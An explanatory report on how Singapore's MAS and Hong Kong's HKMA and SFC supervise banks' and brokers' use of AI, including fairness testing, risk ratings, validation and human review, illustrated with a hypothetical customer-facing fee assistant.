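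The true-positive rate is harder to measure in practice than in the invented example. A bank learns whether its borrowers repaid but not whether the people it refused would have. The rate depends on both, so the bank must estimate the second, perhaps from how similar applicants fared with other lenders. The approval rate needs no such estimate.

### What the published case studies found

The consortium's published cases use synthetic or open data, because a full assessment would reveal a bank's objectives and details about its customers. The cases therefore demonstrate the method but are weak evidence of how fair Singapore's lenders are. According to McCalman, banks in the team also assessed similar real systems internally.

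McCalman's own case was a system for marketing personal loans. The team reasoned that if marketing led someone to take a loan they would not otherwise have taken, the system had some responsibility for what followed. The team therefore compared default rates among customers brought in by the marketing with those of "walk in" customers, both overall and for groups at particular risk. Approval rates would not have measured this harm, which can come from being selected for a loan offer.

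In the underwriting case, Swiss Re's *A journey into Responsible AI* describes a hypothetical insurer that uses a model to decide which existing customers can buy life insurance with fewer medical questions. In Baldassarre's summary, 63% of customers were eligible at no extra price. The insurer wanted the share of eligible customers wrongly left out (the false-negative rate) to differ by no more than 20% between groups. Swiss Re took the 20% from the four-fifths rule, but applying it to false-negative rates makes it much stricter than the original when errors are rare.

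The model passed on ethnicity but failed on gender because it was more likely to leave out eligible men than eligible women. The insurer then set separate cutoff scores for men and women, which brought the ratio inside the limit. Balanced accuracy, the average of the shares of eligible and ineligible customers the model identifies correctly, fell slightly but stayed above the insurer's minimum. Neither of Swiss Re's accounts gives the size of the original gap or the fall.

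Separate pass marks for men and women correct the fairness figure, but a man and a woman with the same score can then get different answers because of their sex. Under principle 2, the insurer would have to justify that use of a personal attribute. A US bank that did the same with loans would have trouble under fair-lending law. Chhun and colleagues consider leaving gender out largely obsolete, because modern models can reconstruct a missing attribute from correlated data.

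### What carries over to generative AI

Chhun and colleagues conclude that bias tests designed for predictive models can't be applied directly to generative AI. The current version of the Veritas software, AI Verify's *Veritas Toolkit*, is a plug-in for Singapore's general framework for testing AI. Its credit-scoring test illustrates the problem, because a user must supply the model's decisions, the true outcomes and a list of which groups are privileged.

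The hypothetical bank's fee assistant supplies none of them when it answers the customer who used a card in Tokyo. It explains a charge but doesn't make a decision, and no later repayment or default provides a label. The bank may know the customer's age and sex from the account, but the group that matters could be people who write in Tamil or in clumsy English, and the bank has no field for that. The toolkit's explanation functions don't fit chat messages either, because they work by changing one column of a table and measuring how the prediction changes.

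The bank can still apply the calculation to parts of the assistant's work that can be counted, such as whether it follows the bank's instruction to pass any report of fraud to a person. Suppose reviewers read a sample of conversations and find 200 genuine fraud reports in English, of which the assistant passed on 180, and 100 in Tamil, of which it passed on 60. The true-positive rates are 90% and 60%, and their ratio of 67% is well below four fifths. The handover is the decision, the reviewers supply the label and the language defines the group. Unlike the lender, the bank can see the cases the assistant got wrong, because the conversations are on file. The check takes reviewers' time, and it doesn't measure whether the Tamil replies were as clear or polite as the English ones, which requires tests designed for free text.

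The same approach works when a language model's output feeds into a decision. If the model summarises loan applications for a credit officer, the bank can compare the officer's approvals across groups with and without the summaries. Chhun and colleagues describe newer methods that examine how a generative system represents groups, how it behaves towards them and how it allocates things between them. The Veritas calculation covers only the last of these. Chhun and colleagues add that financial firms do not yet use generative AI on a large scale where fairness is most at stake, so the gap matters less today than it will if firms start using these systems closer to lending decisions.

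Several of the principles need no calculation and are easy to apply to generative AI. Principle 8 makes a bank answerable for a model it gets from a vendor, and principle 6 holds a chatbot to the standards of the employee it replaces. Principle 13, on explaining decisions to customers, is harder to apply. A bank can tell a refused applicant how many points they lost on each item of the form, but it has no comparable explanation of why a language model produced a particular answer.

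### What later work kept

The more durable part of Veritas was how it organised the work. The method assesses each use of AI in its setting, so the same model can be assessed differently in marketing and in lending. McCalman's team also scaled the effort to risk, based on how many people a system affects, how much it does on its own and how bad its mistakes could be. A research model might be exempt, while a consequential one gets the full assessment. The second phase spread the checks over a system's life, from design to monitoring. This approach applies as readily to a language model as to a scorecard. MAS's guidelines of October 2026 also organise controls by life cycle, and Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management* records them as covering generative AI.

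MAS also continued to draft guidance with industry. The law firm Linklaters traces MindForge, a later consortium that wrote a handbook to accompany the guidelines, back through Veritas to FEAT. The fairness software has changed less. The toolkit's five tutorials cover credit scoring, loan marketing, insurance underwriting and two generic kinds of prediction, and none deals with a model that writes text.

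## What do Singapore's 2026 guidelines on AI risk require?

On 7 October 2026 MAS issued guidelines on managing the risks of AI. They apply to all financial institutions and all forms of AI, including the generative systems that US agencies had left out of their model guidance six months earlier. MAS therefore expects a Singapore bank that runs the fee assistant to list it, rate its risk and control it accordingly. MAS developed these expectations over about two years, starting with a review of what banks were already doing.

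### What MAS found inside banks in 2024

In mid-2024 MAS reviewed how a selection of banks controlled their AI. *Artificial Intelligence Model Risk Management* (2024), published that December, describes the good practices MAS saw. It is an information paper, which carries less weight than guidelines, and MAS asked other firms only to refer to it. The paper is good evidence that certain controls are workable, but it gives only weak evidence of how common they are because it reports findings in phrases such as "most banks" and "a few banks".

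MAS's paper defines a model more broadly than US supervisors did in 2011, including models that turn inputs into decisions or recommendations as well as numerical estimates. For AI, MAS followed the OECD's definition, which covers systems that generate "predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions". Because it includes content, the definition covers the fee assistant, which produces prose. Banks still found AI hard to identify. Some looked for uncertainty in a system's outputs, and the model risk team sometimes decided doubtful cases.

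Much of the AI in use was predictive, such as models that flag suspicious payments or forecast how much cash customers will withdraw from ATMs. Banks were still trying out generative AI on staff tasks like summarising documents and writing code, and most kept a person between the model and the customer. Most would have been unwilling to use the fee assistant, which replies to customers directly.

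One bank had independent staff validate all its AI, in more or less depth according to risk. Most of the others reserved independent validation for higher-risk AI and gave the rest a peer review, for example by another development team in the same reporting line. Such a reviewer has the skill for effective challenge but lacks the independence. MAS thought that even this gave "some degree of challenge". Peer review is a sensible way to save scarce validators' time on a tool that forecasts cash withdrawals. But it relies heavily on the risk rating, because a system that a bank rates too low will not be independently validated.

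Generative AI was harder to check, for much the same reasons as the fee assistant. The more advanced banks tested it at three levels. For the fee assistant, a standalone test would score the vendor's model on public benchmarks. A functional test would check one task in the bank's own setting, such as whether the retrieval software finds the current foreign-transaction fee. An end-to-end test would judge the finished assistant's reply to the Tokyo question.

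MAS used customer complaints as an example of why public benchmarks are not enough. A model that summarises general texts well may do badly on a bank's complaints, because they are private and mention the bank's own services. The bank has to build its own test from past records or have experts write good summaries for comparison. One bank wrote separate validation guidelines for each common type of task, such as summarising or answering questions, which should save its validators from starting over with every new tool.

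### From the draft to the final text

MAS consulted on draft guidelines from 13 November 2025 to 31 January 2026. The draft covered four areas: oversight, risk management systems, life-cycle controls, and capability and capacity (Rahmat Lim & Partners, *MAS consults on proposed Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*, 2025). The law firm Linklaters judged the draft less prescriptive than the EU's AI Act but still likely to require major compliance work (*MAS Consults on New AI Risk Management Guidelines for Financial Institutions*).

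The Asia Securities Industry and Financial Markets Association, a trade association of about 150 banks, asset managers, law firms and other companies, responded in a detailed letter dated 30 January 2026. ASIFMA (2026) supported the overall approach but objected to many of the specifics. Its members would bear the cost of compliance, so it had an interest in lighter rules, but several of its objections point to real difficulties.

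On 20 March 2026, while it was reviewing responses to the draft guidelines, MAS released the AI Risk Management Toolkit, a manual for putting the draft into practice. The toolkit came from Project MindForge, an industry consortium that grew out of the Veritas fairness project. MindForge's first phase produced a risk framework for generative AI in November 2023. The consortium's second-phase members included 24 banks, insurers, capital market firms and other companies, according to Digital Policy Alert.

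The toolkit's main part is an "operationalisation handbook" whose four sections follow the draft guidelines, TechNode Global reports. A supplement collects case studies in which institutions describe the difficulties they met and how they managed the risks. The toolkit also includes an executive handbook for firms at different stages of adopting AI. It covers older AI, generative AI and agents, according to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *MAS launches AI risk management toolkit for financial services sector* (2026). Four days later, the Association of Banks in Singapore issued its own handbook on guardrails, the filters that block harmful inputs and outputs. Rajah & Tann's *Best Practices for AI Governance and Risk Management* describes both this handbook and the toolkit.

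A small insurer with no AI specialists can borrow from the handbook. But the consortium wrote it to fit a draft of the guidelines, so a firm that adopted it in the spring has to check its work against the October text. The handbook is also advice from other firms, and following it does not guarantee that an MAS inspector will be satisfied.

*MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore's financial sector* (Tan, 2026) reports the two dates by which MAS expects firms to comply. The subjects in the table come from Digital Policy Alert's record of the final guidelines.

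| Part of the final guidelines | Subject | Expected |
|---|---|---|
| Sections 3 and 4 | Oversight and risk management systems | From 7 October 2027 |
| Sections 5 and 6 | Life-cycle controls, capability and capacity | By 7 October 2028 |

The four subjects match those in the draft, so the draft is a reasonable guide to what each part contains, though MAS may have changed any paragraph.

### Board oversight and the dispute over a new committee

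Under the final guidelines, the board and senior management should oversee AI risk, with clearly assigned responsibilities. Tan reports that this includes setting the firm's risk appetite, meaning how much risk it is willing to take, and its frameworks, policies and procedures. The board of the hypothetical bank would not need to approve the fee assistant. It might decide that AI may answer customers' factual questions without a person checking, but may not recommend loans. An executive would be responsible for keeping the assistant within that limit.

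ASIFMA thought the draft went into too much detail on the board's duties. It wanted the board to set the strategy and risk appetite, and to leave daily oversight to its committees and senior managers. Most banks already work this way, and a board would probably do a bad job of reviewing individual AI systems.

In the draft, MAS also proposed that a firm set up a dedicated cross-functional committee if its overall exposure to AI risk is material. A number of banks in the 2024 review already had forums where risk, technology, legal, audit and business staff discussed AI together. ASIFMA strongly opposed making such a committee mandatory, arguing that most firms already have a risk or cybersecurity committee that could do the job. It also wanted regional or global committees to count, and a regional officer to be able to serve as the designated senior risk officer, because international banks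 often develop AI centrally.

The people who see different parts of a problem need to meet, but ASIFMA is right that it doesn't matter what their committee is called. Customer service staff know what people ask the fee assistant, technology staff know when the vendor updates the model, and lawyers know what the bank may say about a charge. An existing risk committee could bring them together if AI is on its agenda. The argument for relying on global committees is weaker, because a committee in London may approve the assistant's general design without any member knowing that the Singapore price list changed last week. ASIFMA partly accepted this, since it asked for such reliance only where the firm shows "appropriate local adaptation".

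The draft also left open when overall exposure becomes material. MAS asked respondents how firms should assess materiality, and ASIFMA asked MAS for examples. A bank with a single customer-facing assistant could argue that its exposure is material or that it isn't.

### Finding AI and listing it

In the draft guidelines, MAS wanted firms to have clear definitions and processes for identifying AI, and to make a control function responsible for them. It also wanted firms to keep an accurate, up-to-date inventory of all the AI they use.

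Most banks in the 2024 review kept their inventories in dedicated software, while a few used spreadsheets, which more easily go out of date. An entry for the fee assistant, with the kinds of detail those banks recorded, might read as follows.

| Field | Entry for the fee assistant |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Answer customers' questions about fees and complaints |
| Approved scope | Retail customers in Singapore, through the mobile app; no advice on loans |
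| Owner | Head of customer service |
| Model | Vendor's general-purpose language model, with its version number |
| Depends on | Price list, account terms, complaints procedure, retrieval software |
| Output | Text sent straight to customers |
| Personal data | Yes, including recent card transactions |
| Materiality | High |
| Validation | Passed before launch, with conditions |

The line on approved scope is the most useful. MAS warned in 2024 that approval in one jurisdiction should not automatically count in another, because the data and assumptions may differ. If the bank offered the assistant to customers in Malaysia, the assistant would have to explain different fees and rules, and the entry would show that nobody had validated it for them. The line on dependencies serves a similar purpose. One bank in the review linked its list of AI uses to its registers of data and technology so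 that staff could see which systems a change would affect.

ASIFMA called the burden of a full register entry for every AI use "immense" and warned that it could discourage firms from adopting AI. It proposed full entries for higher-risk uses and a minimal set of details for the rest. For example, suppose a bank has 600 AI uses, 60 of them high-risk, and a full entry has 16 fields. Full entries for every use would take 9,600 fields, while limiting each low-risk use to five fields would reduce the total to 3,660.

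This would save a good deal of work with little loss of safety, provided every use gets at least the short entry. ASIFMA also wrote that the inventory should focus on material uses, but a bank would be wrong to take this to mean leaving the others off altogether, because it can't know that a use is immaterial until someone has found and rated it. Short entries also let a bank notice when a staff tool starts to do something more serious.

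Some of ASIFMA's questions about the inventory have no obvious answer. The association asked whether AI agents that run on the same underlying system each need their own entry, and which uses count as relevant to Singapore when a global bank runs a single platform for many countries. It also asked whether the inventory should still include uses that MAS had put outside most of the draft, such as summarising research papers.

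That exclusion depended on whether AI was integrated into a business process. An analyst who asks a chatbot to summarise a paper is using AI casually, and under the draft the firm would need only basic policies on such use. The fee assistant is part of how the bank serves customers, so the exclusion would not cover it. ASIFMA wanted the lighter treatment to cover more internal tools, such as helpdesk bots, but argued that tools able to produce text for clients should count as integrated.

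### Rating materiality

Most banks in the 2024 review rated AI uses on three dimensions, and MAS included them in the draft. *Impact* is the harm a failure could do to customers, the bank or others. *Complexity* covers the nature of the AI and how new the use is. *Reliance* is how much autonomy the AI has and how much people check its work.

ASIFMA mainly objected to using complexity to rate risk. It argued that a simple model that decides something important for clients may be high-risk, while a complicated internal tool may be low-risk, and that measures of sophistication soon go out of date as technology advances. The draft treated all AI agents as complex, so the measure did not distinguish between them. ASIFMA added that regulators elsewhere were giving complexity less weight. The OCC's framework for US examiners, issued ten months later, also gives it less weight.

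An invented scoring scheme shows what is at stake. Suppose a bank scores each dimension from 1 to 3 and adds up the scores.

| AI use | Impact | Complexity | Reliance | All three | Without complexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scorecard that approves loans automatically | 3 | 1 | 3 | 7 | 6 |
| Fee assistant | 2 | 3 | 3 | 8 | 5 |
| Agent that sorts staff IT requests | 1 | 3 | 2 | 6 | 3 |
| Tool that drafts complaint replies for staff to edit | 2 | 3 | 1 | 6 | 3 |

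When all three dimensions count, the fee assistant ranks above the scorecard, although wrongly refusing someone a loan usually does more harm than misquoting a card fee. The agent that sorts IT requests comes within one point of the scorecard. Without complexity, the scorecard ranks highest and the IT agent scores well below it. A stricter scheme, in which the highest single score sets the rating, would be worse still, because it would rate every use in the table high-risk and no longer help the bank decide where to send its validators.

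But dropping complexity also removes a rough guide to how likely an unforeseen mistake is. Impact measures how bad a mistake would be, and reliance gives some indication of whether a person would catch it. The tool that drafts complaint replies has the same impact and reliance as a template that inserts the customer's name into a standard letter, because staff read both before sending them, but only the drafting tool can invent a refund policy.

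ASIFMA would allow complexity as a secondary factor that modifies the rating, and this seems the best answer. The bank could set the rating by impact and reliance, then use complexity to decide which kinds of tests the system needs. The fee assistant would rank below the scorecard but get a broader set of tests, because its errors are harder to predict and do not show up in a back-test. A bank could have done this under the 2024 review, since MAS described the three dimensions there without giving a formula for combining them.

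ASIFMA also argued that risk comes from how AI is used and that the draft did not clearly distinguish between a model, a system and a use case. For example, the vendor's model behind the fee assistant might also translate internal memos for the bank's staff. A single rating for the model would be too strict for the memos or too lenient for the fee assistant, which serves customers, so the bank needs to rate each use.

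### Controls over the life cycle

The draft's life-cycle controls covered data and model selection, testing, launch and monitoring. MAS asked firms to work out which controls were relevant to each use and to apply them in proportion. Several of these controls are particularly difficult to apply to a system like the fee assistant.

Choosing the test data is one difficulty. The draft referred to the "full range of real-world conditions", a phrase ASIFMA wanted MAS to tighten. In practice, this could mean testing the assistant with misspelled questions, angry messages, questions in Malay, Mandarin and Tamil, and requests it should refuse. No set of test questions is complete, so the bank should keep adding questions from real conversations.

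Most banks in the 2024 review already had controls on model selection. They required developers to justify choosing a complex model over a simpler one, and some made them build the simpler one for comparison. For the fee assistant, the simpler alternative is a menu of fixed answers. If the menu correctly answers 80% of a sample of real questions and never gives a made-up fee, the case for the language model depends on the other 20%, and on whether the harm from the model's mistakes outweighs the value of the extra answers. Banks may be tempted to skip this comparison for generative AI because the technology is fashionable, but it would be one of the more useful things a validator could ask for.

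MAS and ASIFMA disagreed more sharply over *reproducibility*. MAS's 2024 paper took the term to mean that an independent team, working from the documentation, can produce the same results. ASIFMA replied to the draft that repeating results is unrealistic even for older machine learning, and harder still for newer models. It wanted MAS to ask instead for repeatable processes and methods that an auditor can follow. The fee assistant may word its answer differently each time, so ASIFMA is right about individual replies. But the bank can ask it the same 500 questions twice and check whether it answers about the same share correctly. A drop from 94% to 80% would show the bank a problem that good paperwork on its methods would not reveal.

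Once a system is running, the bank has to decide what counts as a change. In the 2024 review, most banks required control functions to approve material changes, and some let certain models, such as those for detecting fraud, update themselves within limits. For example, a bank might let such a model retrain on newer data but not change its design. For the fee assistant, the bank could let staff replace the price list after a routine check but require a full retest when someone rewrites the standing instructions. Changes by the vendor need separate arrangements, since the bank may not be told about them.

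Banks in the review also monitored deployed AI against thresholds, and some set an early-warning level below the one that requires action. The fee assistant's owner might review a sample of replies each week, investigate if more than 2% misstate a fee, and withdraw the assistant if more than 5% do. A few banks were able to switch off mission-critical AI immediately if it went outside its limits.

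The draft covers the treatment of customers in its controls on transparency and fairness. ASIFMA asked what a firm must tell customers when it uses AI to serve them, and what kind of complaints channel it must offer. It also asked which "protected attributes" matter in Singapore when a firm tests for fairness. The 2018 FEAT principles left similar gaps. A sensible minimum for the assistant would be a notice that the customer is talking to AI and a button to reach a member of staff.

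### Independent validation

The draft kept independent validation, the core of model risk management, and applied it to all kinds of AI in proportion to risk. ASIFMA asked for confirmation that "independent parties" could include internal teams separate from the people running the AI. That would match usual practice in banks.

Two of ASIFMA's other requests would weaken the check. In one, it asked whether performance monitoring results could replace periodic revalidation. The idea has some merit for a card-default model, since each year's defaults test the forecasts. But the fee assistant's monitoring team measures only what it thought to measure. If it scores replies for accuracy, it may not notice that the assistant fails to pass on reports of fraud, whereas an independent validator might ask about fraud first.

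ASIFMA also wanted firms to be able to move AI from a small pilot to deployment before they finish evaluating and testing it. It asked about a footnote on pilots in the draft, seeking to know what controls a firm needs before a pilot begins and what triggers full validation. Pilots are valuable for generative AI because real users ask things that testers don't. Most banks in the 2024 review limited how long their pilots ran and how many people used them. Without such limits, an assistant that starts with 500 staff and expands to 5,000 volunteers could reach the whole customer base without anyone deciding to launch it. A bank could prevent this by setting in advance the number of users at which validation must be complete.

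### Staff and capacity

The last set of duties covers the people and equipment a firm needs to run its AI safely. The 2024 review found that banks were training staff and senior executives and investing in validators with technical knowledge of AI. ASIFMA supported training for boards and senior managers, but objected that the draft's description of technical infrastructure went as far as types of computer chip. It preferred a general expectation that systems be "resilient and scalable". Chips change quickly, and a supervisor has little reason to care which kind a bank uses if the service keeps running.

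For the fee assistant, the bank is more likely to be short of people. A team that has validated scorecards for years knows statistics and loan data but may have little experience judging whether a paragraph is misleading. On top of the chatbot itself, the bank would need to pay for reviewers who know its fees and read its customers' languages, and for enough call-centre staff to take over the day it withdraws the assistant.

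### What changed after the consultation

The clearest change from the draft is the timetable. MAS had proposed a single 12-month transition period. ASIFMA's members were willing to accept that if MAS supplied checklists and templates, but the association also suggested a longer or phased period, saying the inventory, life-cycle controls and third-party governance might need more time. MAS gave firms a second year for life-cycle controls and capability. The draft included the inventory under risk management systems, which keep the shorter deadline in the final guidelines.

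MAS appears to have kept a wide scope. ASIFMA wanted the guidelines to cover only AI that a firm buys for itself, not AI that suppliers use in their own work. The final text holds firms accountable for AI in the services they deliver, including AI that third parties develop, operate or provide, according to CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026). ASIFMA had also asked for guidance on how errors spread when several AI agents work in a chain. Tan reports that MAS will consult the industry in 2027 on what further guidance would be useful.

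The other three disputes, over complexity, the inventory and the committee, are harder to judge. Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026) lists the key expectations as oversight with clear accountabilities, managing risk across the life cycle, managing third-party AI, and applying the guidelines in proportion to risk. All four are compatible with both the draft's position on these disputes and ASIFMA's. A cautious bank can satisfy both positions by listing every use but keeping most entries short, giving an existing committee a written mandate for AI, and recording complexity without letting it decide the rating alone.

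Under the phased start, the bank should have an executive who answers for the fee assistant, an inventory entry and a rating by October 2027, but MAS does not expect the full life-cycle controls until a year later. The order makes sense because a bank has to rate a system before it can decide how strictly to control it. However, an assistant launched in late 2026 could serve customers for nearly two years before all the expectations apply. MAS's older rules on technology risk and outsourcing cover that period, but they were not written for an assistant that can misquote a fee.

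## How does Hong Kong supervise banks and brokers that use generative AI?

Several supervisors in Hong Kong divide the work that MAS does alone in Singapore. The Hong Kong Monetary Authority (HKMA) supervises banks, and the Securities and Futures Commission (SFC) supervises brokers and fund managers. The HKMA issued general principles on AI in 2019 and has added to them since, while the SFC issued a circular specifically about language models in 2024. A slide from the government's Digital Policy Office (2026) lists the AI guidance in force in each sector, with three texts from the HKMA and one from the SFC. All four are guidelines issued to firms as circulars.

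### Two letters from November 2019

In the third quarter of 2019, the HKMA surveyed banks and found that many were using AI or planning to, for purposes such as chatbots, marketing and fraud detection. It responded on 1 November with *High-level Principles on Artificial Intelligence*, a letter containing twelve principles. The HKMA kept them general because it thought rigid requirements might hold the technology back, and it lets banks apply them in proportion to risk.

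Under the fifth principle, banks should rigorously validate and test "trained AI models" before using them. The HKMA calls it "preferable" to involve an independent party, such as risk staff, internal audit or an outside consultant. That is weaker than the 2011 US guidance, which made independence central. Internal audit is also an odd choice, because if auditors validate the fee assistant, nobody in the bank is left to check the validation.

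The HKMA says banks should review their AI regularly after launch, and revalidate it where appropriate, because AI can learn from live data and change its behaviour. The fee assistant doesn't learn from its conversations, but its vendor and the bank's staff can change it, so the bank still needs the reviews.

Two other HKMA principles are useful for generative AI, although they were written for older systems. Banks should keep audit logs that let them investigate incidents. For the customer who asked about the Tokyo charge, a good log would include the question, the passages the software retrieved, the standing instructions in force, the model version and the reply. Without it, the bank can't tell whether a wrong fee came from an old price list or the model made it up. Banks should also be able to suspend an AI application promptly and fall back on staff or a conventional process.

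The explainability principle is harder to satisfy. The HKMA wants AI to be explainable to all relevant parties, with "no black-box excuse", at a level that suits its materiality. The bank can show which passage of the price list the assistant used, which is probably the explanation a customer wants, but it can't show why the model produced its answer from that passage. A bank could reasonably argue that identifying the passage is enough for questions about fees, but that argument would be much weaker for an assistant that helped to refuse loans.

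Four days later the HKMA issued *Consumer Protection in respect of Use of Big Data Analytics* (2019), which says banks should validate an application before launch and review it afterwards, checking that the model, its data and its results are reliable, fair, accurate and relevant. A validator of the fee assistant would therefore have to look for wrong fees and for gaps between languages, like the one between English and Tamil fraud reports in the Singapore example. Banks should also tell customers beforehand that AI powers the service, let them ask for a review of its decisions, and explain on request what data and factors affected a decision. They are not expected to explain decisions by systems that look for fraud or money laundering, since an explanation would help criminals.

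### The 2024 circular on customer-facing generative AI

By August 2024, Hong Kong's banks were using generative AI mostly for staff, in internal chatbots and coding tools. The Hong Kong Monetary Authority (HKMA) expected banks to start using it with customers, and on 19 August it issued *Consumer Protection in respect of Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The HKMA reasoned that generative AI has broadly the same kinds of risk as earlier AI, so the 2019 consumer principles should apply to it. It added further expectations because generative models are hard to explain and can invent facts. In April 2026 the US agencies also treated generative AI as different, but they decided not to apply their existing guidance to it.

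The HKMA had systems like the fee assistant in mind. The table lists the main additions and how they would affect the assistant.

| Area | What the HKMA expects | For the fee assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | A clearly defined scope, so that nobody uses the AI in unintended areas | Fees and complaints only; it hands questions about loans to staff |
| Governance | An appropriate committee considers the effect on customers | An existing risk committee reviews it before launch |
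| Governance | Proper validation, with a person in control during the early stage | Staff check replies for accuracy at first |
| Fairness | Outputs that do not disadvantage any group of customers | Validators compare replies in Chinese and English |
| Fairness | In the early stage, a way to opt out or to have a person step in, as far as practicable | A button to reach staff, visible from the start |
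| Disclosure | Tell customers about the AI, its purpose and its limitations | A notice that replies may contain mistakes, with a link to the price list |
| Privacy | Follow Hong Kong's privacy law and the privacy commissioner's advice | Send the vendor no more card data than the question needs |

A bank that can't offer an opt-out should instead give customers a way to request a review of decisions the AI has made. The assistant only explains charges, so it isn't obvious that it makes decisions. But a customer who drops a valid complaint after being told that the Tokyo fee is correct has in effect received a decision. It is safer to let customers ask a person to review any reply about money.

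### What a person in the loop would cost

Human control is the strictest item in the table. The HKMA says a person should retain control "to ensure the model-generated outputs are accurate and not misleading". This most naturally means that someone approves each reply before the customer sees it, so the assistant only drafts replies.

Suppose customers ask 4,000 questions a day. If an employee takes 45 seconds to check each draft reply, the checking takes 50 hours a day, or about seven people. If writing each reply from scratch takes four minutes, the bank would need 267 hours, or about 38 people. A bank that checks every draft therefore still saves most of the labor, but it loses speed because a customer who writes at midnight has to wait for an employee.

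If 2% of the drafts are wrong, or 80 a day, and reviewers catch three quarters of them, 20 wrong replies reach customers. If the bank instead sends every reply immediately and checks a sample of 200 afterwards, all 80 reach customers and reviewers find about three. The bank could use the sample to estimate roughly how often the assistant is wrong, but the check would protect hardly anyone on the day. A bank that relies on sampling in the early stage is therefore not doing what the HKMA described.

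The reviewers' catch rate is the weak point in this calculation, because people who approve 98 good drafts in every 100 tend to stop reading closely. The bank can measure the rate by planting a few wrong drafts each day and counting how many the reviewers catch.

The HKMA doesn't define the early stage. In the same circular it describes the whole sector's use of generative AI as at "an early stage", so a bank launching in late 2026 might claim that the stage is over. The term is better read as referring to each bank's own deployment, because other banks' experience is a poor guide to how generative AI will work with this bank's price list and instructions. A bank could set the end point itself, for example once staff have reviewed 10,000 replies and corrected a fee in fewer than 50 of them. Ideally it would write this down before launch, when nobody is yet under pressure to drop the reviewers.

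### The SFC's circular on language models

The SFC issued its circular on 12 November 2024, two weeks after the government published a policy statement on responsible AI in finance. The circular took effect immediately, though the SFC allowed firms time to adapt, according to A&O Shearman's *Hong Kong SFC issues circular on the use of generative AI*. It applies to "licensed corporations", the legal term for brokers, fund managers and similar firms, when they use language models in their regulated business, whoever built the model. It is meant to guide firms on duties they already have, according to Clifford Chance's *SFC's Circular to licensed corporations* (2024).

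The SFC's circular has four core principles, on senior management, model risk, cybersecurity and data, and outside suppliers. According to Freshfields, the model risk principle requires a firm that develops or customises a model to validate it before deployment, test the system end to end and monitor it continuously. BABL AI's *Hong Kong's Securities and Futures Commission Issues Circular on Generative AI Use* (2024) reports that the SFC also wants firms to separate the people who develop AI from those who validate it. The HKMA is less firm, calling this separation "preferable". A broker that connects a vendor's model to its own price list and writes the instructions has arguably customised it, and would be unwise to assume that these duties belong to the vendor.

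The SFC treats using AI to give clients investment recommendations, advice or research as high-risk. Bad advice can put a client's savings into an unsuitable product, which is usually more harmful than a wrong answer about a fee. For high-risk uses, a person must check that the output is factually accurate before it reaches the user (MinterEllison, *SFC Stresses the Importance of Human Oversight in Using AI*). Firms should also tell clients about the model's limits.

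The HKMA wants human checks for every customer-facing use of generative AI, but only at first. The SFC wants them for as long as a use is high-risk, and does not attach the same check to low-risk uses. A bank following the HKMA's text could in time let its assistant answer harder questions without anyone reading the replies, while a broker following the SFC's could launch a fee assistant without human review in its first week, when the broker knows least about the tool. A firm could sensibly combine the two approaches by checking all replies at the start and high-risk replies for as long as the assistant is in use.

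In *Helpful Guidance on Managing (Non-Cybersecurity) AI Risks from Hong Kong's SFC* (2024), Debevoise expected the circular to influence other regulators because it was clear and practical. The line around investment advice is clear in principle, but an open-ended chatbot can cross it in one message. Suppose a broker's client asks the fee assistant what it costs to hold a certain fund, and the assistant reads the answer off the price list. The client then asks, "Would I be better off in the cheaper one?" Answering that would be a recommendation, so the broker has to make the assistant decline or send the draft to an employee licensed to advise. The broker's validators need to test this handover as carefully as the fees, including with indirectly phrased questions.

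Firms must also notify the SFC of high-risk uses. This duty comes from existing legislation, the Securities and Futures (Licensing and Registration) (Information) Rules, so it binds firms more firmly than the circular does. Davis Polk's *Hong Kong SFC calls for enhanced cybersecurity measures to combat AI-enabled cyberattacks* notes that the SFC restated the duty in a June 2026 circular on cyberattacks. The SFC also encourages firms to discuss plans for high-risk uses early.

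Notification takes little effort, and MAS's inventory doesn't replace it, because an inventory stays inside the firm until an inspector asks for it. The HKMA's 2019 and 2024 letters don't require notification for AI, though banks must still follow its ordinary procedures for new technology. Firms decide for themselves whether a use is high-risk, which weakens the notification requirement. A broker that classifies its assistant as a source of factual information has nothing to report, even if clients regularly get advice from it.

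### The sandbox

The HKMA also learns about generative AI by watching banks try it. On 13 August 2024 it launched a sandbox, a controlled setting for trials, with Cyberport, a technology park that runs a supercomputing centre. The first group of banks ran trials from early 2025 until 31 October 2025, when the HKMA published a report of practical lessons for all banks on preparing data, adapting models, judging outputs and monitoring. It announced the report in *Generative Artificial Intelligence Sandbox* (2025). RegAlert's *AI in Finance regulation in Hong Kong* dates the HKMA's circular on a second group to April 2025, before the first had finished.

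On 5 March 2026 the HKMA, the SFC, the insurance regulator (IA) and the pension regulator (MPFA) opened GenA.I. Sandbox++, an enlarged version of the generative AI sandbox, to firms outside banking. Their *Joint Circular on the Expansion of Generative Artificial Intelligence Sandbox* (2026) admits brokers, fund managers, insurers, insurance brokers, trustees and intermediaries of the compulsory pension scheme, and operators of stored-value facilities such as prepaid cards and e-wallets. Technology companies can take part only as partners of a regulated firm.

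Firms can join the trials for free. Each firm gets computing power, technical help and what the regulators call "early targeted supervisory feedback" from its own regulator. In return, firms report on their progress, share what they learn and submit a final report. Every trial must include some safety work, such as detecting bias or monitoring outputs, and the regulators encourage firms to use one AI system to check another. A trial generally lasts six to eight months, including preparation and the final report.

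The sandbox lets a bank find out whether its supervisor objects to a design before spending money on launching it. It also lets the supervisor see how a system fails before any customers are exposed.

The regulators' selection criteria limit what they can learn. They score applications on innovation, complexity, contribution to the industry and fair use, and give priority to ambitious risk controls over "simpler or commonly adopted cases". The fee assistant might get in, because the regulators list chatbots that use a customer's transaction records among their examples. A small bank that wants to install a standard product, and has two people who understand it, probably would not get in, although its validators may need the feedback most.

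A successful trial is limited evidence that a system is safe. The regulators state that admission is not an endorsement, and a firm must still go through the usual procedures for new technology before launch. They encourage firms to mask customer data or use synthetic data where appropriate. This protects privacy, but synthetic questions are tidier than those from real customers, who might report fraud and complain about a card fee in one misspelled sentence.

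### What changed in 2026

Applications for the sandbox closed on 30 June 2026, and the HKMA issued several circulars in the months before. RegAlert lists one from March on reviewing business models amid digital transformation, one from 2 June on cyber threats that use AI, and one from 22 June supporting the use of AI against financial crime. By the time of the HKMA's 2025 annual report, more than 30% of banks with significant operations in Hong Kong already used AI to monitor transactions, and their plans would raise that share above 80% within two years.

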